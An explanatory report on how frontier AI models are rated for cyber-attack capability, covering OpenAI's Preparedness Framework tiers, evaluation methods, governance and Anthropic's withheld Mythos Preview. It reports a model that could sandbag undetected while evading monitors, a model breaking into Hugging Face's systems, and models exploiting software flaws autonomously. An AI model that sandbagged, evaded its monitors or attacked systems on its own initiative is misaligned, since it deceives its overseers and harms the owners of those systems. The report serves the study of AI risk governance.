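# Risk Ratings of Frontier AI Models for Cyber Capability, and the Consequences of a Critical Rating

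## How a hacking test becomes a risk tier

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Developers test this ability before they release a model, and government institutes and private security firms also test it. Some developers sort the results into tiers that require tighter security, monitoring, limits on who may use the model and, in some cases, a halt to development. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two such tiers, High and, above it, Critical. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

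### One attack, imagined

Suppose a hospital lets patients upload referral letters through its website. The program that handles the uploads doesn't check something about each file that it should. This omission is a *flaw*, and nobody notices it for years. Then an attacker works out how to make a file that lets them run commands on the hospital's server. That file, together with the procedure for using it, is an *exploit*.

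If the company that maintains the upload program does not know about the flaw, the flaw is a *zero-day*, and the hospital has no fix to install. The name refers to the number of days the company has had to fix the flaw, according to NDSLIC's *Zero Day*, a North Dakota government explainer. Once the company learns of the flaw, publishes a warning and issues a fix, the flaw becomes an *N-day*, and the hospital is exposed only until it installs the fix. Many organisations are slow to install fixes. The security vendor Tenable reports in *What are zero-day vulnerabilities?* that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in a US government catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. A model that is good only at exploiting N-days can therefore still do plenty of damage.

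Suppose the hospital had a better security team, one that installs fixes within hours, runs the upload program in a sealed compartment (a *sandbox*) away from the patient records, and watches for odd behaviour. This makes the hospital a *hardened target*. The attacker's file may still work, but it gives the attacker control of only the sandbox. To reach the records, the attacker needs a second flaw to break out and perhaps a third to gain an administrator's powers, and has to use all of them without setting off an alarm. Much of the argument over ratings is about how hardened the targets in the tests were.

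### From threat model to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities, sets out the steps that lead from a test result to an obligation. The first step is a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at one hospital falls far below that threshold, but an attack on every hospital that runs the same upload program might reach it.

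OpenAI uses the threat model to define a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that would make the harm meaningfully more likely. The Critical threshold, for instance, covers a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help. Nobody can test a model on every such system, so OpenAI uses automated tests as a proxy, and staff decide beforehand what score on each would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI also uses slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators, to check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can do.

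The automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It also weighs how sound the tests were, so a score alone does not decide the outcome.

If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The committee may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold and judges the result for a model it wants to sell. It brings in outside testers when it decides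 that a release warrants them.

### Ability and residual risk

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. These statements are compatible because the threshold concerns the model's ability, which testers measure by trying to remove its protections. OpenAI calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, run at its strongest settings with the best available tools. The claim about safeguards concerns the version customers get, which has the protections on. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls the portion of risk remaining after security measures *residual risk*.

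In the hospital example, a stranger asks the released model for an exploit against the upload program, and the model refuses. The stranger then finds a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the model to help anyway, but a monitor blocks the answer, and after several more tries the company closes the account. A vetted security researcher gets more help through a *trusted access* scheme. The residual risk is the chance that somebody gets past these safeguards and does severe harm, or that the model attacks something on its own initiative. Refusing malicious requests doesn't reduce this second risk, and OpenAI treats it as a separate pathway with its own monitoring.

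A Critical rating changes what the case for release rests on, though it doesn't prove that a release is reckless. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. A broken filter matters little if the model is too weak to do the harm, but the case for releasing a Critical model depends entirely on the filter and other safeguards. Someone who steals the model's files can also run it without the developer's monitoring.

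### Four kinds of evidence

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, testers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model shows that it broke in by reporting the string. Scoring is quick and hard to dispute, but each exercise contains a planted problem that can be solved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a study of an Anthropic model by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that even expert-level exercises test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models, reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. A high score can therefore overstate a model's ability to carry out a real attack. *AI agents put offensive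 cyber within reach of novices*, by the research organisation RAND, suggests that the exercises may also be near saturation, the point where the strongest models solve nearly all of them.

Exploit benchmarks test models on real software flaws. Testers often give the model an N-day (a flaw that is already publicly known) with a description, and check whether it can produce a working exploit. One weakness is that these benchmarks can cover too few kinds of software. CVE-Bench, a public exploit benchmark, contains only web applications, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports on an earlier model's tests and safeguards, calls it a limited measure of overall risk for that reason.

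Memory is the worse problem, because a model's training data may include published flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. To address this, OpenAI built a second set of tasks from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model has to work its way from machine to machine. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, argues for such tests on the grounds that flag exercises and exploit benchmarks leave out the structure of an intrusion: finding exposed services, gaining a foothold, gathering information, and spreading to other machines.

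Ranges are still easier to attack than real networks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for actions that would trigger an alert, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI says its own range has less clutter than a network in real use, which makes the right path easier to spot. RAND wants tests to include active defenders, but acknowledges that this costs much more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill.

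Expert-supervised attempts to hack real software are the tests closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Its experts stepped in only for safety and to validate results, and could not offer ideas. This is strong evidence, but it covers very few targets and depends heavily on the details of the set-up. OpenAI's experts later determined that Astra's first successful browser attack had worked against a build that lacked some of the production version's protections. Astra then adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations because some systems may remain unpatched. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how hardened the targets were. The lab tests also had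 no security team watching for intruders.

### Why a score is a lower bound

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts and computing budget. A strong model scores low when elicitation is poor. The budget alone can make a large difference. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI tested models with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. About 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber exercises required at least 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the recorded score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest ones first.

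Refusals also lower scores, and OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to deal with. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being detected.

For such reasons OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That seems right for the task under test, but the score may not be a lower bound on what the model could do in a real attack. The model may already remember the flaws it is tested on, and the test network may be undefended, so the score can overstate what the model could do to the hospital.

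### What twenty attempts can show

Suppose testers let a model attack the hardened hospital 20 times, each attempt independent of the others, and it fails every time. If its true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

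Zero successes in 20 attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, applies the formula to its own count of zero and gives upper limits of 22% for 12 trials and 9.5% for 30. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in medical statistics in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

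Attackers, for their part, need not stop at one attempt. With a 10% chance each time, the probability of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If a model has a 10% success rate, a tester who runs 20 tests has about a 12% chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who then made 20 attempts with the same model would have an 88% chance of getting in.

Both sums assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful here. Twenty runs against one target may all fail at the same obstacle, in which case the tester learns little more than from a single run, and the attacker's extra attempts are worth less too. More trials help if they are independent. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests of harmful output. Running that many flag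 exercises is practical, but running that many supervised attacks, each lasting a day or more, would be much harder.

The arithmetic also explains why two accurate summaries of one test can look so different. Irregular reported that Astra solved nine of ten attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The nine-of-ten figure matters more if an attacker can fail unnoticed, while the average matters more on a closely watched network, where each failure may alert the defenders.

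### Met, or not ruled out

Successes and failures on a test are not equally strong evidence. Kaur shows that if a test procedure produces a false positive one time in a hundred, a single reproduced success multiplies the odds that a model has an ability by a hundred. When successes are rare, a run of failures hardly changes those odds, however long it is. But Kaur accepts failures as good evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model that had it would show it often.

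Testers need working examples to show that a model meets a threshold, and for Critical those examples must be against hardened systems. To rule the threshold out, they need the model to fail a test that a model with the ability would probably pass. Once models saturate a test by passing nearly all of it, testers can no longer use it to rule the threshold out. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models came close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, which left AISI little room to measure anything stronger.

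OpenAI takes precautions even when it is unsure whether a model has reached a risk tier. It said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed the preset scores on capture-the-flag exercises, CVE-Bench and OpenAI's cyber range. OpenAI described excelling on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule that out.

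Astra went through the same stage one tier higher. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. The finding that Astra met the threshold came on 1 September, more than three weeks after those precautions began.

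## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: what High and Critical mean and require

OpenAI rated Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. When it published that version, OpenAI said that none of its models had reached Critical. OpenAI set out the rules for High in some detail but left much of the work on Critical for later. An earlier version, from December 2023, used a different scale, which some descriptions of OpenAI's ratings still use.

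### Four levels became two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. In each area, staff were to run the same tests on the model without safeguards, for a "pre-mitigation" grade, and with them, for a "post-mitigation" grade. OpenAI could release a model only if every post-mitigation grade was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if every post-mitigation grade was high or lower. A model graded critical without safeguards could therefore be released if its safeguards lowered that grade to medium or below.

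Version 2 of the framework has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its work. It also changed the meaning of High and Critical, which are now thresholds of ability. Safeguards therefore don't lower a model's rating, and Astra is still Critical with every filter switched on.

OpenAI also stopped repeating the tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now called flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of version 2, agrees that the method was flawed. A safeguarded model usually refuses when a tester simply asks for help, so it scores low, but a user with a jailbreak can still get the help. The old scheme did at least name a level that the safeguards had to reach. Version 2 requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is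 sufficient.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tiers grade | Risk, before and after safeguards | Ability |
| Tiers | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation grade of medium or lower | For High and Critical models, safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Condition for further development | Post-mitigation grade of high or lower | For Critical models, sufficient safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified standards |
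| Outside audit of test results | Promised | Where OpenAI decides that a release warrants it |

Version 2 now allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra. Critical is often wrongly described as the level at which models are unsafe to release, as in Axios' December 2025 article *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*.

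### Which risks count

The framework covers only severe harm. The 2023 text used the same threshold for economic damage as version 2, but its threshold for human harm was "many individuals" instead of thousands.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is also plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. An attack on every hospital that runs the flawed upload program would be plausible if someone could trace a causal path from the model to the harm, measurable if tests could track the abilities involved, and severe if the toll passed the bar. It would be net new if nobody could have done it at that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier model. This criterion separates the attack from ordinary crime, since hackers already break into hospitals. The attack would meet the last criterion if people felt the harm at once or could no longer prevent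 it.

Cybersecurity met OpenAI's criteria, as did biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion on the grounds that it did not meet them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that argument wholly unconvincing.

### The wording of High

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The main bottleneck is skilled people. A gang with three good hackers can attack only a few hospitals at a time, and a model that did the hackers' work would remove that limit. OpenAI counts a model as removing the bottlenecks if it automates either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

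OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as reasonably hardened, or which flaws are relevant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the threshold "pretty vague" and objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model might make human attackers far more productive long before it could replace them. OpenAI introduced its two routes with "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck might count. But the three tests it used for High in February 2026 all measured what a model does on its own.

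OpenAI added to the confusion in December 2025 by describing High differently from the framework. It said High models can either write zero-day exploits that break into well-defended systems remotely or meaningfully help with complex, hard-to-detect intrusions. The exploit criterion is stricter than the framework's definition of High and close to its definition of Critical. The intrusion criterion is looser than the framework's, since assisting with an attack is much easier than automating it.

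### The wording of Critical

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, as OpenAI confirmed in September 2026. The first is that the model can use tools to produce "functional" zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". The second is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

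A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. It could qualify by writing exploits in a laboratory without attacking a network, or by planning and running a novel attack on the hardened hospital, even if it had no stock of zero-days. OpenAI's examples of novelty include new methods of command and control, the channel an attacker uses to direct machines they already control. The attack condition doesn't include the words "many" and "critical", so a few hardened targets might be enough.

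The exploit condition is the hardest part to interpret. "Functional" means that the exploit has to work, whereas the 2023 definition of High required only proofs of concept. "All severity levels" presumably means that the exploits must include the most serious kind. "Without human intervention" rules out hints from an expert, though a person still has to set the task.

OpenAI gives no number for "many", and a tester could count products, kinds of product, or the machines that run them. One flaw in a popular browser affects a vast number of machines but only one product. OpenAI also doesn't list the protections that make a system "hardened". In the hospital example, the protections were fast fixes, a sandbox and people watching for intruders. It is unclear whether a system still counts as hardened in a test where nobody is watching.

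"Critical systems" may be the hardest phrase to interpret. OpenAI's account of the danger mentions military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure, which suggests targets such as the controls of a power station. A browser is critical only in the looser sense that so much else depends on it. In its plain-language summary of the Astra finding, OpenAI wrote of "many well-protected systems" and left out "critical". It was probably just simplifying, since the full definition appears further down the same announcement. Still, anyone who doubts the rating has reason to question whether the systems involved count as critical.

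In 2023, OpenAI's exploit condition required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no test could confirm. Version 2 changed "all" to "many", so that a model could be found to meet the condition, and added "hardened" and "critical" to rule out easy targets. The attack condition has not changed since 2023. High was also harder to reach under the 2023 text, whose example was an exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by the owner. A model that broke into one hardened browser unaided would have looked like a High model under that text, and it still isn't obviously Critical under version 2.

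*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical threshold as "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing version 2 of the framework, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met it. Models may have improved faster than the critic expected, or OpenAI may have interpreted "many" in the definition generously. Both could be true, and the definition is too loose to determine which explanation is right.

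### What each threshold obliges OpenAI to do

A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. A High rating in cybersecurity also has consequences inside the company. OpenAI requires security controls to protect the model, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means that the model pursues something its developers did not intend, such as attacking a system on its own initiative. OpenAI also commits to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

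The security controls for High include multi-factor login, access to models only for staff who need it, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. These are sensible, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that nobody can judge a company's security from a list of principles. It suggests that OpenAI instead report that competent attackers tried a particular attack and failed.

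It is also unclear when the misalignment safeguards apply. The table of duties requires them for models with High cyber ability, but the explanation beside it ties the danger to models that also have "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this ambiguity but could not resolve it. The question began to matter in practice in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release also drew a legal complaint.

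At Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model that can break into hardened systems might attack from inside the laboratory, or a dishonest employee might use it to do so. In Astra's system card, OpenAI accepted that the framework also required safeguards for internal deployment.

The halt clause requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This is a weak requirement, because OpenAI can meet it by writing standards down, without publishing them or getting anybody outside the company to agree to them. A separate duty to have sufficient safeguards during development would still constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met that duty.

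"Further development" is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI set a comparable limit in the 2023 version but said that the limit should not stop work that makes a model safer. Version 2 has no such exception, so a strict reading of the clause forbids even safety training on a Critical model, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended. OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and whether that complied with the clause depends on how one reads both phrases.

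### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) makes the decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the group, because the group cannot "filibuster".

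Only the board can overrule leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. A release does not need the committee's advance approval, so this check works only if the committee chooses to use it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises readers to think of OpenAI "as doing whatever leadership wants". That judgement is as much about the people as the rules, but the rules do let leadership do what it wants unless the board steps in.

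The group also depends on whoever does the testing. In 2023 OpenAI gave this job to a Preparedness team, which was to send a monthly report to the group, leadership and the board. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, weeks before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has weakened its written commitment to outside checks. In 2023, it promised that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards. Version 2 provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording weaker but more honest, on the grounds that OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

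If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the advisory group to handle the report urgently, while the group's chair and leadership arrange an immediate response. This fast track does not lower the standard for release.

The 2023 text illustrates the fast track with an example about a critical cyber rating. In it, staff find a better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next one will reach critical in six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the new model until safeguards can bring the risk down to high, with an outside audit to confirm it. OpenAI had much less time in the real case of Astra, because it based its warning of 7 August 2026 on tests from "the past few days" and had reached its conclusion only the night before. It did not mention the fast track.

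### When safeguards are enough

OpenAI has to establish at least one of several claims for every route to severe harm that it lists in a Safeguards Report. For malicious users, it can argue that the model won't help them even under attack, that monitors will catch the abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that it can't act alone, that overseers will stop it, or that the system around it leaves it no means of doing harm.

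That last argument more or less fails for a Critical cyber model, because acting without human help is part of what makes a model Critical. The case has to rest on the other arguments, which are harder to prove. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* especially questions evidence from past behaviour, since a model that rarely misbehaves could pass every test and still cause a catastrophe after release.

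The critique's broader complaint is that OpenAI never states how sure it has to be that its safeguards are sufficient. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could apply to any dangerous ability at any level, and OpenAI uses it for both High and Critical. Its framework suggests ways to measure individual safeguards, such as how much effort an attacker needs for a successful jailbreak or how fast staff fix a new one. But it sets no minimum standards for these measures, and all of these examples are for High.

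Under the marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the clause, particularly because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information that backs this up. It expresses no confidence that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals, but it favors a public promise over none and adds that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

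Whenever the advisory group judges a set of safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The conditions of the marginal-risk clause do not apply to this step, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without any public announcement. When OpenAI announced that Astra was fit for release, it based its case on its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

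### How High came into use

In its first months, version 2 had little effect on cybersecurity because no model reached High. Scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises then rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, but predicted that models would reach that rating "in the near future".

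On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned publicly that any new model might reach High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason was the models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks practical. He added that any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". If so, the models of that time mainly endangered poorly defended targets, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement's discussion of well-defended systems. OpenAI then kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High as well.

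GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI presented the rating as a precaution in the system card, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

According to the card, OpenAI chose its tests by studying past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. It matched one test to each skill. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench, the benchmark of flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, and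 OpenAI called the two results comparable. The models also tied on capture-the-flag exercises. The cyber range counted toward the rating too, but on these two tests the first model rated High hardly differed from the last one below that threshold, which is a good reason to treat a borderline model as High.

Under the new tier, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers. In March 2026 OpenAI extended the High safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later compared with Astra, was also rated High. OpenAI stated in August that it had tested Sol and earlier models for frontier cyber abilities and rated them High rather than Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September,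 almost seven months after it first used High for cybersecurity.

### A rewrite still in progress

In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year, though a review need not lead to changes. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on compliance with California and EU law in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

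OpenAI's plan to replace the framework became public on 18 August 2026, after the company had found that Astra might be Critical and after another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun and that most of the framework dated from 2023. That overstates the framework's age, since the 2025 revision replaced the scale, the criteria and the method of judging safeguards. But the attack condition for Critical and leadership's right to decide without the advisory group do date from 2023.

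OpenAI did not finish the rewrite before it rated Astra. The September announcement repeats version 2's two conditions for Critical, and the system card refers to the "current" framework. OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to finish the rewrite first. The rewrite was meant to settle the rules for Critical before OpenAI had a Critical model and a commercial reason to release it.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published version 3 of the framework. It has instead described new practices one at a time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed written, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), and reported that OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November,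 describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. Version 2 requires the group to assess every release that the framework covers, so the new wording is either looser or refers to a wider set of decisions. OpenAI has not yet published the text that would make clear which.

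## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld over its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, almost five months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The decision was not based on a risk rating. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber tier, so it did not require the company to hold the model back.

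### A policy with no cyber threshold

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026 it worked much like the framework, requiring Anthropic to apply a set standard of safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. But the thresholds covered only weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed "Cyber Operations" in a separate table of capabilities that needed investigation. It defined the category as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits.

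That is close to OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic attached very few requirements to it. Anthropic said it would consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". It didn't set a threshold because it did not yet know where the line should be, and because it thought the defensive uses of the same abilities might make stricter safeguards unnecessary.

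Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped even this. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removal. They suggest Anthropic may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

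If so, the timing was awkward. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Six weeks later the company restricted access to the model, one of the measures it was supposed to consider under the deleted passage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic judged under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low. It said it withheld the model because Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and a broad release could have helped attackers do the same. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic's testers were most concerned about the model's ability to combine partial exploits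 into complete attacks. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that it trusted to stop misuse by the general public.

Because the decision was voluntary, Anthropic could have reversed it the next day without breaking its policy. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had amended the policy to clarify that the company could take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. OpenAI's leadership also has wide discretion, but its framework requires the company to decide whether a model has crossed a stated threshold, and Anthropic had no such threshold to apply.

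Anthropic's best-known safety policy still had no threshold for cyber capability, the risk that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for legislation from June 2026, does list cyber among four catastrophic risks that the law should address. The company also published a separate framework to comply with Californian law, which covers cyber offence and has a system of tiers. Anthropic may think this framework is enough.

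### What Mythos Preview did in tests

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers searched for zero-days. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test their guesses, and wrote up what they found with a proof-of-concept exploit. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

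One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data that the other computer has not yet confirmed receiving. Each confirmation can shrink or delete gaps, or add one at the end of the list. The code checked where a confirmed stretch ended but not where it began. It would also crash if one confirmation deleted the only gap and added a new one. That looked impossible, because the confirmed stretch would have to begin both before the gap and after everything confirmed so far.

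Mythos Preview found a way to make both comparisons come out true, which crashes the machine. OpenBSD compares two positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from the other, and if they are about 2^31 apart, the result overflows and takes the wrong sign. An attacker can trigger the crash by sending a starting position that far away. The search that found this took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

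Mythos Preview stands apart from earlier Claude models in its ability to take control of a machine rather than just crash it. In one benchmark, Anthropic tries each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5. The highest grade reached by Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, was a single 3. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Without human help, it also wrote an exploit that gave an unauthenticated user on the network complete control of a FreeBSD file server. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for exploits of this kind in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

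The most quoted figure is the 181 working exploits that Carlini and colleagues count for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into exploits. Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The 181 are successful attempts, and almost all of them used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two, Mythos Preview still succeeded with others, and it exploited four distinct flaws in all. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine running without the browser's sandbox and other protections. In the hospital example, the attacker's file runs, but the test doesn't show that it could reach the patient records.

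Anthropic reports one exploit that got further. It chained four flaws in a web browser, which Anthropic did not name, and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. That is much closer to the ability described in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it published, so it withheld the details and posted cryptographic hashes, which act as digital fingerprints of the documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it matches the hash posted in April, but until then the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

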